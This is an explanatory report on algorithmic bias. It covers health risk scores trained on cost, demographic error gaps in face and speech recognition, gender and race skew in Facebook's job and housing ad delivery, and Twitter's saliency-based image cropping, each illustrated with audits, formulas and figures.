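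Let *Y* be the true outcome, such as illness, and *Y′* the proxy, such as cost. A simple model predicts the proxy from inputs *X*, so its prediction is *S* = E[*Y′* | *X*]. A larger model also uses *Z*, and predicts *L* = E[*Y′* | *X*, *Z*]. The difference between their average squared errors on the true outcome is:

E[(*L* − *Y*)²] − E[(*S* − *Y*)²] = E[Var(*Y′* | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y′* | *X*, *Z*)] − 2E[Cov(*L*, *Y* | *X*)]

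The first two terms on the right give the improvement in predicting the proxy, which is never negative. This improvement equals the extra spread that *Z* adds to the predictions among people with the same *X*. The extra spread increases the error on the true outcome unless it follows that outcome closely enough. The covariance term measures how closely it does. If the covariance is zero or negative and *Z* changes the predictions at all, the larger model is worse at predicting the true outcome.

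A simpler condition applies when *Z* is a single input with a linear effect on the prediction. The developer should leave *Z* out if, among people with the same *X*, it is related to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions, or is unrelated to the true outcome on average.

Cost and illness are closely linked, but the same input can predict a higher value of one and a lower value of the other. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain why using arrests as a proxy for crime, and the same reasoning applies to medicine. Suppose two patients each cost $10,000 last year. One lives near good clinics and costs $2,000 a year plus $2,000 per condition. The other has poor access to care and costs only $2,000 per condition. The first must have had four conditions and the second five, because a patient with good access reaches the same bill with less illness.

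Suppose that, on average, half of each patient's conditions remain active next year and their access to care stays the same. The first patient will have two conditions and cost $6,000, and the second will have 2.5 and cost $5,000. A model that uses only last year's bill gives both patients the same score. With access to care as an added input, the model predicts costs more accurately, but it then gives the healthier patient the higher score.

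The team tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the original to protect patients' privacy. It compared two models that predicted future cost. One used all 150 available inputs, including race, other demographic details and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it selected more Black patients for the programme. The team removed all the demographic and spending inputs together, so the comparison does not show which of them made the larger model's results worse.

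The result does not justify using small models or leaving out race in general. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, extra inputs generally help. Even when the difference is not random, checking the condition requires some knowledge of the true outcome, and developers usually choose a proxy because they lack that knowledge. Including race can also compensate for a fault in another input. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a model that underestimated Black participants' risk of disease, partly because their family histories were less complete. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half that the model ranked as higher-risk, and adding race raised that share to 74.4%.

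### The case for predicting cost

Cost has advantages as a label. Insurers already record it for every patient, and it combines illnesses of different severity into a single number. A count of conditions would give mild and severe illness the same weight. Care management is also partly meant to save money, so a patient with high future costs might be a good candidate. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable and note that others in the industry made it too. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used models, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

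They reply that total cost is a poor guide even to savings. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put patients in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home, so avoidable cost is a better thing to predict.

Optum objected to the study on other grounds. Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that the company called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many data elements other than cost to select patients. The objection has some merit, since a score is only one part of a hospital's process. But at the hospital in the study, where doctors and other information were also part of that process, the racial make-up of the programme was close to what the score alone would have produced.

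A competitor's test of its own product poses a stronger challenge. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) examined two models that predict cost for people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They compared 135,247 Black patients with an equal number of white patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of one model's scores, white patients had 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients 21.5. The other model also showed almost no gap, so predicting cost does not always produce the disparity found at the hospital.

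Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoided it partly because the models do not use past costs as an input and make little use of procedure codes. That would fit the finding of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, but Rode and Leida's own figures point to another explanation. Black and white patients in the matched sample had nearly the same number of conditions (9.4 and 9.3), yet Black patients cost more ($978 a month against $915). The sample therefore lacked the shortfall *d* in the formula above, so a cost label could not pass it on to the models. Retraining the models with past costs as an input would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

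The Milliman test may also have missed the shortfall because it counted only conditions that appeared in insurance claims. Rode and Leida acknowledge that this leaves out undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients had more of these, they were sicker than the count indicated. The hospital study could partly check for this problem using laboratory results, which the Medicare data lacked.

Some models are supposed to predict spending. Medicare, for example, pays private insurers according to the expected cost of their members. A formula fitted to historical spending can still perpetuate past inequality, because it will pay insurers less for members of groups that received too little care. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, propose adjusting the formulas to meet fairer spending targets, and report that this need not make the predictions less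 accurate. Switching to a measure of illness, as in the hospital case, would not settle how much Medicare should pay.

### Have vendors changed their labels?

The study quickly led to political pressure. New York officials asked UnitedHealth to show that the product did not discriminate. In December 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to five large health companies and two federal agencies, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, published by Wyden's office. Obermeyer worked unpaid with the manufacturer's engineers to rebuild the model to predict a different outcome.

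It is not clear that the rebuilt model ever replaced the original. In February 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee that he did not know which version the company was selling, and that none of the companies with such products had publicly disavowed them (transcript, *Artificial intelligence and health care*). In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), he stated more firmly that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", but he did not name them or describe how he knew. He estimated that cost-predicting models as a whole affected the care of about 150 million people a year. That is an estimate of how many people the models scored, and far fewer would have lost a place in a programme.

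Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 does little to settle the matter. Optum's undated product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, advertises the software as "predicting future risk" and offers a profile of each person's "predicted needs". Neither phrase shows what the model was trained to predict. Obermeyer argues that developers should not be able to describe a cost prediction as a prediction of risk or need, and that buyers should test whether a product accurately predicts what its maker claims, both overall and for protected groups.

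Some public programmes publish what their models predict. The Maryland Department of Health's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook*, revised in January 2025, defines the outcome of one model using federal indicators of preventable hospital stays. This outcome is close to the avoidable-cost label in the 2019 experiments, but it counts hospital stays instead of dollars. It may still miss patients who have trouble reaching a hospital, but outsiders can see which outcome was chosen and test it.

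## Who is missing from the data: face and speech recognition

The health risk score was biased because of its label, so more records of Black patients would not have fixed it. Face and speech recognition usually have reliable labels, because a photo either shows a particular person or does not, and a listener can write down what a speaker said. With these systems, people more often suspect that some groups are scarce in the training data (representation bias) or in the test data (evaluation bias).

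A shortage of examples raises a group's error rate in two ways. First, the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so what a model learns from 100 faces is about three times as uncertain as what it learns from 900. Second, a small group has little weight in training. Suppose a model uses one cut-off for everybody, and training selects the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes. Moving it would cause new mistakes on 3% of group A and prevent mistakes on 20% of group B. With 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B, the move would add 27 mistakes and prevent 20, so the cut-off stays where it is. With 500 from each group, the move would add 15 mistakes and prevent 100, so the cut-off changes.

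A test set drawn from the same collection as the training data underrepresents the same groups, which can hide the errors. Suppose the software gets 1% of faces wrong in one group and 30% in another. On a test with 900 faces from the first group and 100 from the second, it makes 9 + 30 = 39 mistakes, an overall error rate of 3.9%. With 500 faces from each group, the error rate would be 15.5%.

### Google Photos

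In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show, had labelled photos of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". The label was false and repeated an old racist insult, which is enough to call the output biased. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. When Wired tested the app in 2018 with thousands of animal pictures, it found many other species but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". The New York Times reported in 2023 that the app still could not find gorillas.

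Blocking a label prevents the insult, but the underlying model may still confuse the images. It is also harder for outside testers to check whether it does, because they can no longer see the label.

The usual explanation, which two former employees gave the Times, is that Google trained the model on too few photos of Black people. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, because Google has published no full technical account and nobody has released the make-up of the training data or the result of retraining on a different set. Outsiders also could not tell how unequal the app's mistakes were. A Google engineer said at the time that it had earlier labelled people of all races as dogs, and outsiders had no error rates to compare across groups.

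### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial tools, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets had too few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers then divided into "lighter" and "darker".

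The table gives the share of faces that each tool got wrong in April and May 2017. The last row is calculated by applying each group's error rate to the mix of people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
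| Everyone in the new test set | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Everyone, with IJB-A's mix of people | 2.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

The products were biased in that the companies sold them for use on all faces, but they were far less accurate for one group. A benchmark like IJB-A would have made this hard to notice. Its designers had aimed for geographic diversity, yet 59.4% of the people in it were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Another standard benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. A face recognition system scored 97.35% on it in 2014, but its developers did not break the figure down by race or sex.

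Face benchmarks can leave out the faces that are hardest to detect, because many large ones consist of images in which an automatic detector found a face. If the detector misses some dark-skinned people, the benchmark won't include them, and testing on it can't reveal the failure.

The parliamentary portraits varied in quality, and the European ones tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's tool made no mistakes there on men or lighter women but misclassified 23.8% of darker women, so differences in photography between countries could not account for the whole gap.

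None of the companies described their training data in their documentation. The researchers suggested that darker skin might correlate with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in that data, but they had no way to check.

#### What the vendors changed

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst group shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. This contrast suggests naming the companies helped, but nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's earlier versions, so they may have been improving too.

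The repeat audit is also evidence about what caused the errors. The software did better on the same photos, so the photos must have contained enough information to classify most of the faces correctly. IBM and Microsoft stressed the role of training data in their announcements, but they did not publish the new data or separate its effect from that of other changes to the software, so it is unclear how much the data contributed. The companies did not have the test photos, but they could have rebuilt the set from the description in the 2018 article. Their tools may therefore have improved more on politicians' portraits, like those in the test, than on everyday pictures.

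### Matching a face to an identity

Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. A classifier looks at one photo and picks from categories that its makers chose. Face recognition software turns each photo into a list of numbers, compares two lists, and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold *T*, the software declares a match. It can therefore make two kinds of mistake, each with its own rate in a group *g*:

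False positive rate = P(score ≥ *T* | two different people from *g*)

False negative rate = P(score < *T* | two photos of the same person from *g*)

On a phone, a false negative keeps the owner out and a false positive lets a stranger in. In a watchlist search, a false positive can lead to an innocent person being accused, as the US Federal Trade Commission alleged happened to customers of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

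Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka measured both rates for NIST in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019). They objected that people were citing research on gender classifiers as proof of faults in face recognition software, which that research had not tested. They tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, drawn from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

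False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, whereas false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality application photos, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. The concern about recognition software was therefore justified, although the gender studies had not established it.

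Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false positives between groups in some developers' search algorithms. Idemia was one of these developers, as was NEC, whose algorithm was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested. The researchers also described algorithms from Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as having stable false positive rates.

Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, reversing the usual pattern. This fits the idea that developers train on the faces they can collect most easily. The evidence is indirect, because a developer's location is only a rough guide to its data, and NIST did not see the training sets or try to explain the results.

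#### The gaps in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, but large gaps between groups remain in some products. *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 presentation by Grother, shows one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35, using the same match threshold for every country. The algorithm wrongly matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons. For two men born in Ghana, the rate was about one in 1,550, or 15 times as high.

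Searching a database increases the number of chances for a mistake. If a search consists of *N* independent comparisons, each with false positive rate *p*, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A search for a man in a database of 1,000 other men from his country and age group would have about a 4% chance of returning a false match at the Polish rate and a 47% chance at the Ghanaian rate. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that this calculation does not apply to some search algorithms, so their users need separate tests. In one such test, Grother reports a false match in about one in 1,300 searches for East European men and one in 16 for East Asian women. These figures come from particular tests, so they do not show how large the gap is in a typical product.

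British police use a search tool with gaps of a similar size. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the software that searches photos in the Police National Database. At a low threshold, its false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

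Some analysis tools that do not identify anyone are also improving. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that gaps between groups were narrowing among the newest products that estimate a person's age.

### Speech recognition

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech-to-text systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The study used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and sex and the length of the clip, and compared the systems' output with human transcripts.

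The team measured the *word error rate*:

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the software replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words the person said. If someone says "and my mother was a teacher" and the software writes "and my brother was teacher", it has replaced one word and left out another, so the rate is 2/6, or 0.33.

Across the five systems, the average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate (0.27 and 0.15) and Apple's the least (0.45 and 0.23), and both had nearly twice the error rate for Black speakers. The gap was wider for unusable transcripts. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 is considered unusable, 23% of Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of white speakers' clips had unusable transcripts. The outputs are called biased because Black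 speakers get less benefit from products such as dictation software.

#### Sound or vocabulary?

These systems combined an acoustic model, which interprets sounds, with a language model, which estimates how likely words are to follow one another. Either could have caused the gap, because many of the Black speakers used African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation.

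Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether the systems lacked words that Black speakers used. They listed every word in each system's transcripts and compared the lists with what people had said. The vocabulary of Google's system included at least 98.7% of the words spoken by Black interviewees and 98.6% of those spoken by white interviewees.

They next examined word order. The companies' language models were not public, so they used three public ones instead, including GPT-2. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of plausible next words a model has to choose among, so a lower figure means the text is easier to predict. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for Black speakers' words and 55 for white speakers'. The Black interviewees used fewer different words, which made their speech easier to predict overall, even though the model handled some dialect grammar badly. For example,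 its perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor".

Finally, the team found 206 short phrases that a Black and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had both said word for word. The average error rate across the five systems was about 0.19 for Black speakers and 0.10 for white speakers. Since the words were identical, the difference had to come from the sound, such as pronunciation, rhythm or the recording itself, and not from vocabulary or grammar.

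Errors also rose with dialect use. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few dialect features, and their median error rate of 0.20 was close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, North Carolina, where dialect use was heaviest, the median was 0.38. Equipment may explain part of that rate, because the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, so regional accents could also have contributed to the gap between the two groups, although error rates were similar in the two Californian locations.

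The experiments support the claim that the fault lay in how the systems handled sound, but they do not show what caused it. The article calls a shortage of recordings of Black speakers the "likely cause", and Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* describes this as speculation by Koenecke. The team had no access to the companies' training data, so it could only infer that the acoustic models were weak and could not check whether they had been trained on too few recordings of Black speakers.

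The 2020 figures describe products that are now more than six years old. A later audit, *Careless Whisper* (2024), found a kind of error that an average word error rate can hide. It tested Whisper, OpenAI's transcription software, on recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in 1.7% of their clips, compared with 1.2% for people without aphasia. Invented text was more common in clips with long pauses, so a fair test has to include people who speak haltingly as well as people with different accents.

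### Why balanced data may not be enough

Adding people from a neglected group to the data helps if their absence caused the errors. It may do little about errors caused by the camera or the choice of threshold.

Default camera settings tend to expose light skin better than dark skin. If a photo is too dark to show a person's features, more training examples cannot restore the missing detail. The 2019 NIST test offers some evidence that photography matters. On US mugshots, taken with equipment set up to photograph all races well, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. On lower-quality border-crossing photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates than others. The comparison is imperfect because the photos showed different populations, and the mugshot result could also reflect the time between a person's photos.

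Lighting is a weaker explanation for false positives. NIST notes that false positive rates differ between groups even in good photos, and that one reason can be that the training data has too few faces from some groups. A model trained on few faces from a group may not learn what distinguishes them, and so give two strangers from that group a high similarity score.

Thresholds can then turn a difference in scores into a larger difference in outcomes. Most operators use one threshold for everybody, so if pairs of strangers in one group tend to get higher similarity scores than pairs in another, the software will wrongly match more of them. Researchers can miss this if they set a separate threshold for each group to equalize the false positive rates, then compare only the false negatives. The results may look equal even though customers don't use the software that way.

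A classifier's reported error rate also depends on which results are counted. After Gender Shades, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women on its own version of the test, while the repeat audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the faces for which its software was more than 99% confident. Face++'s 2017 tool misclassified 34.5% of darker women but only 0.7% of darker men, as one would expect if it tended to label doubtful faces as male. Face++ provided no confidence scores, so outsiders could not test whether a different cut-off would have helped.

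Research on voices also points to several causes. Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, studied software that checks a speaker's identity. All 12 entries in a 2013 competition had performed worse for women, with error rates 49% higher on average, and researchers had blamed a training set with two men for every woman. The models Hutiri and Ding studied were trained on a more balanced set, in which 61% of speakers were male, but still performed worse for women and for people from outside the United States. Hutiri and Ding found sources of bias at every stage of development, including choosing tests and setting thresholds. They did not retrain the models on balanced data, so the study does not show how much of the gap would have remained.

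A higher threshold reduces false positives in every group but also discards correct matches. According to the Guardian, British police leaders raised the threshold for searches of the national database after learning of the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the decision. Some investigators use no threshold and ask for a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, from every search. The software then returns 50 faces even if the suspect is not in the database, and it is up to the officer reviewing the faces whether an innocent person comes under suspicion.

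## What the system optimises: job adverts and image cropping

The goal a company sets for a system can lead it to treat groups differently, even when the company has accurate labels and plenty of data on every group. Facebook chooses adverts partly by how likely people are to respond to them. Twitter used to crop photos around the spot where people would probably look first. Neither goal includes sex or race, and no advertiser or user had asked for disparities, but researchers found disparities by both sex and race in each system.

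### How an auction picks the audience

A Facebook advertiser writes an advert, chooses who is eligible to see it, sets a budget and selects an objective, such as clicks. Facebook then decides which of the eligible people actually see it. Whenever it has space to show someone an advert, it runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advert's score:

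Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is the amount offered for the action the advertiser wants, and Facebook usually sets it on the advertiser's behalf. The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely this person is to take that action. The quality score rates the advert's text and images. The advert with the highest total value wins the space.

Suppose an employer bids $10 per click and the quality score has no effect. Facebook predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click, so the advert is worth $0.30 when the viewer is a man and $0.20 when the viewer is a woman. If the best rival advert is worth $0.25 for everybody, the job advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. A difference of one percentage point in predicted clicks produces an all-male audience. In practice the value of rival adverts varies, which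 softens the effect. If the best rival's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $0.50, the job advert wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women.

Competition can have the same effect when men and women are equally likely to click. Suppose the job advert is worth $0.25 for everybody, but shops bid more to reach women, so the best rival advert is worth $0.20 for men and $0.30 for women. Again, only men see the job advert. Someone who knows only the final audience cannot tell which explanation is correct.

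The predictions in both examples may be accurate, and the employer gets clicks at the lowest price. Few people would object if a cosmetics advert reached mostly women, but people who never see a job advert are less likely to apply, however well qualified they are. US law also prohibits discrimination in adverts for jobs, housing and credit.

### The price of women's attention

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found evidence for the second explanation. They ran a Facebook advert reading "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in 191 countries, with all adults eligible to see it. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was widest at the ages when people build careers. Facebook showed the advert 34% more often to men than to women among those aged 25–34, and 45% more often among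 those aged 35–44.

Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it (0.167% against 0.131%), so accurate predictions of clicks should have favoured women. Women also use Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached did not depend on a country's record on women's education, employment or legal equality, as it might have if the system had learned local prejudices.

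The remaining explanation was price. Facebook's suggested bids were about five cents higher on average for women than for men, with the largest gap between the ages of 25 and 44. Advertisers may pay more to reach women because they expect more sales, as data from a separate online retailer suggested that women were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket after clicking on an advert. The careers campaign paid the same average price per click for both sexes, about 12 cents, but this does not rule out the explanation, because the campaign had one maximum bid for everyone and could have lost the more expensive auctions.

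The advert also reached more men than women on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. Women received only 14% of the showings on Instagram, where men were more likely to click, so predicted response may have contributed to the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker could not observe the auctions and call their evidence on price "suggestive rather than conclusive", so the cause is only a tentative inference.

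### Same budget, different advert

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of price more directly in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changed nothing else. The audience was more than 55% male for the cheapest campaigns and less than 45% male for the most expensive. This fits the idea that adverts with small budgets lose the auctions to be shown to women.

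The team then kept the budget and eligible audience the same and changed the advert. An advert for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the two adverts had only a link and a blank image, their audiences were 48% and 40% male, respectively.

To test whether Facebook had learned this from the first viewers' clicks or its software had classified the pictures in advance, the team made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. Among all US users, the audience was roughly 60% male for the invisible "masculine" pictures and roughly 45% male for the invisible "feminine" ones, much the same as for the visible versions. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software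 must have been classifying the images.

Facebook's system also delivered job adverts to skewed audiences. The audience for lumber job adverts was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85% women, and the audience for taxi company adverts was 75% Black. All the adverts ran at the same time with the same budget and eligible audience, so they faced the same competition. The differences had to come from how Facebook's system handled the adverts' content.

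Facebook reports the sex of an advert's audience but not its race, so the team inferred race from location. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, they uploaded a list of white voters from some of the state's media markets and Black voters from others. They then used Facebook's report of where people saw the advert to estimate how many of them were white. The team could not classify the showings outside these areas, which were about 10% of the total.

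With this method, a regional difference can look like a racial one. To guard against this, the team ran each housing advert twice, swapping the areas the second time. The audiences for the housing adverts ranged from an estimated 27% white for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses. The team ran the job adverts with only one arrangement of areas, so regional differences may account for part of the racial skew in their audiences.

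### Are the people who see the advert better qualified?

A platform could defend a job advert's skewed audience by arguing that it shows jobs to the people qualified to do them. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defence by pairing vacancies that required similar qualifications but were at companies or in industries with different shares of women.

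| Job | Workforce with fewer women | Workforce with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% at car dealers generally) | Reeds Jewelers (62% at jewellers generally) |

Both adverts in a pair ran at the same time, for the same eligible audience. If the platform considered only qualifications, the share of women who saw each one, *s*₁ and *s*₂, should have been about equal. The researchers measured the difference with a standard test:

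*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s* is the share of women in the two audiences combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the audience sizes. A *Z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. With 1,000 viewers for each advert, shares of 45% and 40% give a *Z* of about 2.3.

The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, all nine runs skewed towards the existing workforce. For example, more women saw the advert for Instacart than the one for Domino's. On LinkedIn, one of the nine runs barely passed the threshold for statistical significance, which would happen by chance in over a third of such sets of tests. The LinkedIn result is less certain, however, because the samples were smaller and the researchers inferred viewers' sex from their location, which LinkedIn withheld for 31–43% of them.

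The advertiser's objective also affected the skew. The researchers first asked Facebook to show the adverts to people likely to act on them. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank for all three jobs, but at least two of the three runs for each job remained significantly skewed. An employer can therefore reduce the skew by choosing the second objective but cannot count on removing it.

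These experiments support the inference that Facebook's delivery system skewed the audiences and that differences in qualifications did not explain the skew. Imana and colleagues suggest that the system learned from data reflecting who already does these jobs, but they could not confirm this without seeing the data. Women may also have been more interested in working for Instacart than for Domino's, even if they were equally qualified for both. But a system that predicted interest accurately would still leave some willing applicants unaware of a job.

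### Meta's correction

In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a US government case over discrimination in housing adverts. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty at the time, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. It also agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, and later extended it voluntarily to job and credit adverts. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

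The system compares two shares for each group *g*. *E* is the group's share of all the adverts that the eligible audience saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days, and *D* is its share of the showings of this advert. "Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning:

Variance = ½ Σ |*E*<sub>g</sub> − *D*<sub>g</sub>|

If men and women each account for half of the eligible showings, but 60% of the advert's showings go to men and 40% to women, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A tenth of the advert's showings would have to move from men to women to match the baseline.

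The system changes who sees an advert by multiplying bids. In the first auction example, a multiplier of 1.3 for women would raise the job advert's value from $0.20 to $0.26, enough to beat the rival at $0.25. The real system uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of variance to predict whether raising or lowering the bid will reduce the variance. It does not receive each person's sex or race. To measure the variance, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

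Under the agreed targets, 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 showings must have a variance from the baseline of no more than 10% by sex, and 81.0% must meet the same limit by estimated race. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that the outside reviewer verified that the system met the standards. Meta chose the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and pays it. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies and runs no test adverts, so it has little means of checking those totals.

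Meta could also meet the targets without any advert reaching more people. Suppose an advert is shown 600 times to men and 400 times to women, and the baseline is an equal split. Cutting the men's showings to 400 would bring the variance to zero without reaching one more woman. Showing the advert again to women who have already seen it would also lower the variance. An advert with 1,000 showings counts the same towards the targets as one with a million, so Meta could even meet them by correcting mainly small campaigns. Imana and colleagues point out in their 2025 evaluation that the settlement permits all of this, though that does not show that Meta has done it.

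They also ran the same adverts with and without the correction. The correction reduced the variance, but the corrected adverts reached fewer people and cost more per person. An alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's method, at a lower cost, so fairer delivery did not have to reduce reach. Advertisers may not be free to balance an audience themselves. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate careers campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the campaigns because its rules barred job adverts aimed at one sex.

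European equality bodies have since ruled against the way Facebook delivers job adverts. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook mainly showed adverts for "typically female professions" to women and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025). France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, ruled on 10 October 2025 that the system indirectly discriminates by sex. It recommended that Meta make job adverts non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report its measures, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

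### Twitter's cropping tool

From 2018 Twitter used a model to crop photos for previews. Its engineers trained the model on records of where people look in pictures. The model gave every point in a photo a *saliency* score, a prediction of how strongly it would attract attention, and the software cropped around the single point with the highest score.

In September 2020 users began posting photos to test Twitter's image cropping. In a picture of a Zoom call, the preview showed a white user and cut out his Black colleague. In another photo, it showed Senator Mitch McConnell but not Barack Obama, as WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* reported. People had reason to call such crops biased, because skin colour does not make someone less important to a photo.

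Twitter had tested the model before release and found no racial or gender bias. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff combined two faces in one image, recorded which face scored higher, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a smaller preference.

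Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, repeated the exercise inside the company with 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photos for each comparison, which cut the margin to one point. An even-handed tool would pick each group 50% of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the departures from that figure, which correspond to these rates:

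| Comparison | Group picked more often | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The bias was real but much weaker than the viral examples implied. A tool that picks the white person in 54% of mixed pairs still picks the Black person in 46%. Someone who tried five different pairs would see it pick the white person every time about 4.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% if the tool had no preference, so a short run of tests reveals very little. Users were also more likely to share a striking result than a dull one. But a small average bias can still matter on a large site. In a million such pairs, the tool would pick the white person 80,000 more times than the Black person.

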